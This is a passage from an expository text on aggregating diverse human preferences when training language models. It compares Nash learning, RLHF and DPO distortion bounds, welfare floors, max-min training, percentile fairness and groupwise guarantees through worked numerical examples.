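Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward model. They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy, meaning the set of probabilities with which a model gives its answers, that does best against its strongest rival:

*π*\* = the policy *π* that maximizes the minimum, over all rivals *π*′, of P(*π* beats *π*′)

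This describes a game between two policies, and *π*\* is its Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can gain by switching policies. No other policy beats *π*\* more than half the time. To approach *π*\*, training repeatedly compares the model's answers with those of a blend of its current and original versions, and uses the model's estimated chance of winning as the reward.

Nash learning is thus majority approval with randomization, a method voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one answer wins a majority against each of the others, the lottery always gives that answer. In the 60/40 example at sensitivity 5, Nash learning always gives A, so B's supporters do worse than they would if a randomly drawn labeler chose the answer.

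Randomization matters when majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups, which make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of people. The 30 percent always choose the second answer over the first. One group of 35 percent always chooses the first over the third, and the other always chooses the third over the second. Each group picks at random between any other pair. RLHF always gives the first answer, and a small change in the size of the groups can make it always give the second. Nash learning gives the first two answers 35 percent of the time each and the third 30 percent, and small changes in the groups shift these figures only slightly.

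In the earlier example, majority votes among Ann, Ben and Cat cycled through three ways of dividing 100 coins. Nash learning would choose each division a third of the time, giving each person an expected 33.3 coins. This is better than an optimizer that keeps replacing one division with another, but every draw still leaves someone with nothing. Those unequal results average out over the many queries a chatbot answers, but not for a group that draws its tax schedule only once.

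### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares these methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that in the least favorable population, average utility is half of what it could have been.

Everyone's utilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. A person chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(β × (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where β (beta) is how sensitive choices are to differences in utility on that scale. If people choosing between the best and worst possible answers pick the worst one 1 percent of the time, β is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. The results for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward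 model.

| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning | (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>), or about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO, free to give any answer | At least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the Nash figure |
| RLHF and DPO, kept near a reference model | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing the pairs |

At β = 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43 percent (1/2.34) of the best average utility, even if the model has to stay near a reference model. No method can guarantee more from a single comparison per person. To see why, suppose 19 percent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 81 percent get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Each answer then wins about half of its comparisons against any other. The special answer is worth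 about 2.3 times as much on average, but the data don't show which answer it is.

RLHF can do far worse when the penalty keeps the model near its original version. The following case adapts the construction from Gölz and colleagues, again with β = 4.6.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone except the 4 percent would benefit from getting c as often as possible, but the original model almost never gives c and the penalty keeps it that way. The choice is therefore effectively between a, worth 0.21 on average, and b, worth 0.04. But if nearly all the comparisons involve c, a wins 4.6 percent of its comparisons and b wins 4.9 percent, so b gets the higher reward and people receive about a fifth of the utility they could have had. At β = 10, with a worth 0.1 to the large group, a minority of 2 people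 in 10,000 is enough to produce the same mistake, and a is then worth 500 times as much as b on average.

The minority wins in this case, so RLHF is not simply majority rule. Nash learning avoids this outcome because it compares a with b directly. But the example requires labelers to see c vastly more often than the model would produce it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

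A worst-case bound holds for every population, but it doesn't predict the result in a typical one. In the 60/40 example, sensitivity 5 corresponds to β = 15 if each person's less preferred answer counts as 0 and the largest gain as 1. A is then worth 0.2 on average and B 0.4. Nash learning and RLHF both choose A, which gives a ratio of 2, while the bound for Nash learning is 7.5. The bound also doesn't show who loses. Always choosing B would give the best possible ratio of 1 but leave 60 percent of people with their less preferred answer every time.

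### Recovering average utility

Votes alone can't determine average utility, so maximizing it requires an extra assumption or extra data. Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry: for every person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. In any pair, the majority then chooses the answer with the higher average utility. Their "sign estimator" fits scores to agree with as many choices as possible, ignoring the size of the score differences.

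In tests on simulated people modeled on real ones, the sign estimator disagreed with the group's true average preference on 8 percent of pairs, compared with 12 percent for standard RLHF. The tests weren't designed to be symmetric, which makes the result more encouraging. But the 60/40 example isn't symmetric either, and at sensitivity 5 the estimator chooses A. The estimator amounts to majority approval plus a condition under which the majority also has more at stake.

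*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) adds data on how long people take to choose. It uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence about two options until the evidence reaches a boundary, then chooses one option at +*b* or the other at −*b*. The evidence drifts toward the preferred option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, so people who care more decide faster. If we ignore response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with a sensitivity of 2*b*.

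At sensitivity 5, A's supporters in the 60/40 example would take about three times as long to choose as B's supporters. We can therefore use response times to detect a difference in how strongly the two groups feel, which we can't see from the votes alone. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns each choice and its time into an estimate of that person's difference in utility. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many people approaches the true figure, here 0.6 units in favor of B. The method works even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

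The researchers tested the response-time method on simulated data and on a real experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. Its estimate came close to the true average, while a method that used only the choices had a fixed error no matter how much data it had. Nobody has tried the response-time method on a language model's training data, because the standard datasets don't record response times. Labelers who knew about the method could also click quickly to appear to care more.

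Other objectives need still more information. When each of two answers wins half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may feel strongly in opposite directions. A designer who wants to avoid serious losses has to tell these cases apart, and can't do so from one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under some conditions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people about three answers at a time.

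### Whether summed rewards are a compensation test

None of these methods is designed to find Pareto improvements, since none lets a person who would lose from a change block it. Maximizing average utility comes closer to the compensation test. In a group of 100, B's 40 supporters gain 120 units in total and A's 60 supporters lose 60. If the units were coins, B's supporters could pay each of A's supporters 1.5 coins and still be 30 coins ahead, so B would pass the test.

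But reward represents satisfaction with an answer, which people can't transfer to one another as they can money. The total also requires a common scale, as any sum of utilities does. The Bradley-Terry model defines a unit by how consistently a person chooses. At sensitivity 1, a person picks their favorite 73 percent of the time when the two answers differ by one unit. A's supporters may have chosen inconsistently because they hardly cared, or because they were tired and reading quickly. If each of them really stood to lose more than 2 units, A would have the higher total.

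Response times have the same weakness. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary *b*, so a cautious person who takes longer over every decision counts as caring less. They discuss how to adjust the method when boundaries differ. Aouad and colleagues justify the average with Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine the weights. Just as measuring in money favors the rich, measuring by consistency or speed favors people who decide firmly and fast, and Robbins would have asked for evidence that they care more.

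## Building protection for losers into the reward

An objective that counts votes or adds up welfare sets no limit on what one person can lose. In the earlier game where 16 coins arrived every round, the vote-maximizing rule gave one player nothing and the other three 5.33 coins each. The simplest way to limit such losses is a welfare floor, a minimum level of welfare for every person or group. With a floor of 3 coins, the same rule could give the other three players at most 4.33 coins each.

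### Welfare floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out how to apply floors to a language model that chooses between two answers to each query. Their baseline is a model that tosses a coin. The welfare of person *n* is

*U*<sub>n</sub> = the average over all queries of *d*<sub>n</sub> × (*p* − ½)

where *d*<sub>n</sub> is how much more the person values the first answer than the second, and *p* is the model's probability of giving the first answer. The designer gives each person a weight *w*<sub>n</sub> and a floor *b*<sub>n</sub>, and then solves

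maximize *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>*U*<sub>N</sub>, subject to *U*<sub>n</sub> ≥ *b*<sub>n</sub> for every person *n*

If the assumptions of the earlier result about random labelers hold, each person's welfare depends only on the model's average effect on a shared set of features. The problem is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with thousands of people.

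Suppose Cat and nine other people share a model that answers two kinds of question equally often. The nine each prefer answer A by 1 unit on both kinds. Cat prefers answer B by 6 units on the first kind and by 2 units on the second. The table shows total welfare over one question of each kind. The model always gives A on the second kind, so only its behavior on the first kind changes.

| Floor for everyone | Chance of A on the first kind | Cat | Each of the other nine | Total |
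|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| No worse than under a random dictator | 87% | −3.2 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| Lose at most 5% of one's best possible welfare | 37% | −0.2 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| No worse than coin tosses | 33% | 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Highest attainable minimum | 29% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 2.86 |

The way to help Cat that takes the least from the others is to give B more often on the first kind of question, where she has the most at stake. Each unit she regains takes a total of 1.5 units from the other nine. A designer who set no floor but counted each unit of Cat's welfare 1.5 times would be indifferent between A and B on these questions, and could choose the same mix of answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A binding floor, meaning one that changes the result, acts as extra weight on the person it protects, and other floors add no weight. The designer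 chooses the floor and the weight is calculated from it, whereas income weights have to be chosen in advance.

Each unit added to Cat's floor lowers the total by 0.5, which equals her extra weight. The fall per unit never gets smaller as the floor rises. Once Cat reaches 2 units, the model already gives B on every question of the first kind, and each further unit would lower the total by 3.5.

### Choosing the floor

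The coin-toss floor is the Pareto standard with a coin-tossing model as the baseline. The designer can always satisfy it, since the coin-tossing model does, but it gives everyone a veto. If Cat preferred B by 3 units on both kinds of question, her floor would eliminate the other nine people's entire gain.

The random dictator is the labeler drawn by lot for each query, as in that earlier result. Wojtowicz and colleagues call such a system strategyproof because nobody gains by lying about which answer they prefer. As a floor, it protects a small minority very little. Cat has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so this floor raises her welfare only from −4 to −3.2.

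The 5 percent floor limits Cat's loss to a share of the most she could gain, which is 4 units if the model always gives B. This weakens the veto by allowing small losses. All of these floors compare Cat only with herself, so changing the units of her utilities wouldn't change which models her floor allows. The highest attainable minimum compares her with the others, so it needs a common scale, as does the total that the designer maximizes, whichever floor applies.

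Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a compromise based on "public spirit", under which people accept personal losses in proportion to the benefit to everyone. At the halfway setting, nobody may lose more than the average person gains, so Cat could lose about 0.32 units.

They tested floors on the five-country Community Alignment dataset, the source of their earlier finding about 2,387 people who compared language-model answers. They estimated each person's preferences over 15 features. RLHF, maximizing total welfare and the random dictator all left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Nobody fell below the floor when there was one, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose.

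Wojtowicz and colleagues chart this drop without giving a number for it, but another of their results limits how large it can be under the random-dictator floor, though not under the coin-toss floor. On this dataset, the random dictator delivered 26 percent less total welfare than the maximum. A model that leaves everyone at least as well off as the random dictator does can't deliver less in total, so the random-dictator floor lowers total welfare by at most 26 percent.

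Most of the loss in total welfare came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data would let the model move back toward the utilitarian optimum and make everyone else better off. This is the holdout problem again, although these people aren't bargaining and may just have unusual preferences. A designer could reduce the number of vetoes by setting floors for groups instead of individuals, but a group can meet its floor on average while some of its members lose badly.

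### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach is to make the lowest welfare the whole objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced max-min training, in which developers group labelers who make similar choices and fit a separate reward model to each group. They then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller. In their movie-review example, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced very positive reviews and ignored length. They report that max-min training did better than existing methods on both GPT-2, a small model, and a larger one.

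A lemma in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows why the two objectives differ. If a change gives each member of a majority some amount of welfare and takes the same amount from each member of a minority that is already worst off, average welfare rises but minimum welfare falls, however small the minority is.

For the same reason, a tiny group can determine the outcome. If one person in 1,000 has 5 units of welfare and everyone else has 20, max-min training would take 10 units from each of the other 999 to raise that person to 5.1. Max-min training can also reward hostile preferences. In the earlier example, nine heretics and a fanatic start with one cake each. The fanatic counts the heretics' cakes as his own losses, so he starts out as the worst-off person, and maximizing the minimum would give him about 15 of the 20 new cakes.

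In practice, a small minority may instead get too little protection, because the developers must learn its preferences from few examples. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse the reviews it got, and it needed to make up about 20 percent of the labelers to do nearly as well as the majority.

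Their remedy is to use everyone's data to learn which traits matter to people, and each group's own data only to estimate how much that group cares about each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with ordinary max-min training. The method should help a minority that weighs common traits differently from other groups, but not one that cares about a trait nobody else does. Max-min training is also unstable and needs a lot of computation to fit several reward models, according to *MPO* (2025).

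### Percentiles instead of utilities

Max-min training can pick the wrong group if the groups' rewards are on different scales. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid needing a common scale by using percentiles. A policy's score for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than that one. They call a policy *q*-quantile fair if everyone's score is at least *q*, and prove that there is always a policy that gives everyone a score of at least 1/*e*, or about 37 percent.

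The proof uses the policy at the center of mass of all possible policies. A person's welfare here is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, so the policies that someone likes less than the central one lie on one side of a flat cut through the center. Any such cut leaves at least about 37 percent of the volume on each side, by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum.

Suppose three people have to divide a bill of 100 coins. If they split it equally, each pays less than they would in 44 percent of all possible divisions. No other division does better for everyone, because someone would have to pay more than a third. With many people, the figure falls to 37 percent.

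When people's interests conflict less, a much higher guarantee may be possible, so Alamdari and colleagues search for the highest one available. They tested this in a simulation where an inspector can monitor one of five warehouses at a time and each of five people cares about a different warehouse. They drew the scale of each person's losses at random. To measure inequality, they put each person's result on a scale from that person's worst possible outcome to their best, then calculated the Gini coefficient. It was 0.02 for the percentile method, 0.29 for maximizing the minimum and 0.44 for maximizing the total, a method that almost ignored one person.

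This is an advantage if differences in scale are meaningless. But if the person with the largest numbers really stands to lose the most, the percentile method discards the information needed to protect her. A low percentile could mean a slightly longer commute for one person and the loss of a home for another. The percentiles also depend on which policies count as possible. Adding many policies that are terrible for everyone would raise everybody's percentile without helping anyone.

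### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different users different answers. The college advice chatbot in the earlier example rarely mentioned the Pell Grant because most of its users didn't need it. With information about which students had low incomes, it could mention the grant only to them.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turn this idea into a guarantee. The designer lists groups in advance, which may overlap. The system learns which groups each user belongs to and asks each user for one comparison. With enough data, every listed group gets the distortion bound that Nash learning achieves only for the population as a whole. At the earlier value of β = 4.6, each group gets at least 43 percent of the average utility that its best fixed mix of answers would give it. This rises to nearly 100 percent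 if all the group's members share a favorite answer and the model is free to give that answer every time.

Overlapping groups make this difficult. With ten groups, a user could belong to any of about a thousand combinations, far too many to learn separately. The algorithm instead keeps one mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. After every comparison, it shifts those groups' mixes toward answers that win. It also gives more weight to a group whose mix would have done better than the blend. Adding groups requires little extra data, but small groups still need many comparisons from their own members.

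Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well it served each group.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
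|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 |
| Coffees served at random | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm with one mix for everyone | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The worst-served group ended up further from its best result when the system learned what the whole population liked than when it served coffees at random. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, so the advantage could be smaller for other groups. A second study used ratings from a language model playing people of different ages and backgrounds. Distortion in that study was 1.07 with different mixes and 1.36 with Nash learning.

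The method works because one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else's. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of the users get 1 unit from the first answer and nothing from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mix of the two answers gives an average of 0.5, while giving each user the answer they prefer gives 1. If the two options are speed limits for the same street, the town can't have both, and the average stays at 0.5.

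Some shared rules treat groups differently, such as a tax schedule with a lower rate for parents. But other taxpayers then have to make up the lost revenue, and the guarantee assumes that people's utility depends only on what they receive. The designer of a rule that binds a whole group still has to choose who loses.

### A fair share over many decisions

A town that ranks housing applicants every month can balance its decisions over time even if it always uses the same formula. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study formulas that score each applicant by a weighted sum of features. They want a group of 40 percent of voters who agree on the weights to agree with the resulting ranking on at least 40 percent of all applicant pairs.

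Suppose 60 voters want to house older applicants first and 40 want to house younger ones first. Averaging their weights produces a formula that always puts older applicants first, so the 40 disagree with every comparison. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each voter's weights as an arrow and choose the arrow *θ* that minimizes

the sum over voters of (angle between *θ* and the voter's arrow)²

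They call this the angular mean. In the example, the two camps' arrows point in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 from the minority's. If the applicants' features are spread evenly in all directions, two formulas agree on a share of pairs equal to

1 − angle / 180

which gives the majority 60 percent and the minority 40 percent. The main theorem in the paper establishes that the angular mean always gives each type of voter at least its proportional share.

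The way it does this is less appealing. Suppose the only other feature is waiting time, which neither camp cares about. The formula then gives age a weight of 0.31 and waiting time 0.95, so it agrees with both camps partly by chance. Putting the shortest waits first would satisfy the guarantee as well as putting the longest first. The minority would do better under a random order, which would agree with each camp half the time.

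In three real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donation and trolley problems, people's preferences were similar enough that the angular mean hardly differed from the ordinary average. Baharav and colleagues then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, which covers 404 people, the worst-served person then got 0.3 times a proportional share of agreement under the ordinary average and 3.3 times under the angular mean. One person's proportional share is 1/404, so even the angular mean matched that person's wishes on fewer than 1 percent of pairs. The guarantee gives substantial protection to a large bloc that agrees on the weights, but almost none to one person with unusual views.

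A method called Proportional Sequential Borda did much better, matching the worst-served person on about 19 percent of pairs. It fills the ranking from the top, and after each choice it reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to that choice. As with storable votes, people who get their way have less influence on what follows. The method also gives each voter type its share within every ranking, rounded down to a whole number of pairs. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed formula can do this, although the gap shrinks when each ranking includes more applicants. But under this method, applicants can't work out their scores from published weights.

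Counting pairs has the same weakness as counting wins on California's ballot. A voter could get the promised share of agreement from trivial comparisons and lose all the important ones.

### Finding the losers and the baseline

A floor protects people only as well as the designer knows what they want. In the Community Alignment data, Wojtowicz and colleagues had an average of 57 comparisons per person, and the preferences they estimated predicted about three quarters of held-out choices. They also split each person's data in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation hurts or helps everyone else. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. Someone estimated to be safely above the floor could therefore be below it. The floor doesn't protect people who are missing from the data, as the Swiss citizenship applicants would be from a record of citizens' votes.

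People can also gain by misstating their preferences. Suppose Cat claims that answer A on the second kind of question hurts her by 4 units, when it really hurts her by 2. To keep her at the coin-toss floor, the model gives A on the first kind only 17 percent of the time instead of 33. Her true welfare rises from 0 to 1, and each of the other nine drops from 0.33 to 0.17. Standard RLHF already rewards exaggeration, because labelers gain influence by answering more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to. A floor gives people a new reason to exaggerate, because it protects those who appear to lose.

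A coin toss is a reasonable baseline for choosing between two chatbot answers, but it is less suitable for tax schedules because nobody currently lives under a randomly chosen one. In the common-fund game, the choice of baseline determined who counted as a loser, and a floor set at equal division would rule out every other division.

Setting no floor is also a choice, because it lets a person lose any amount if that increases the total. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make a similar point about unweighted averages in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and floors. They argue that RLHF already involves such choices, since developers decide who labels the data, and that explicit floors at least let other people see the choices and contest them.
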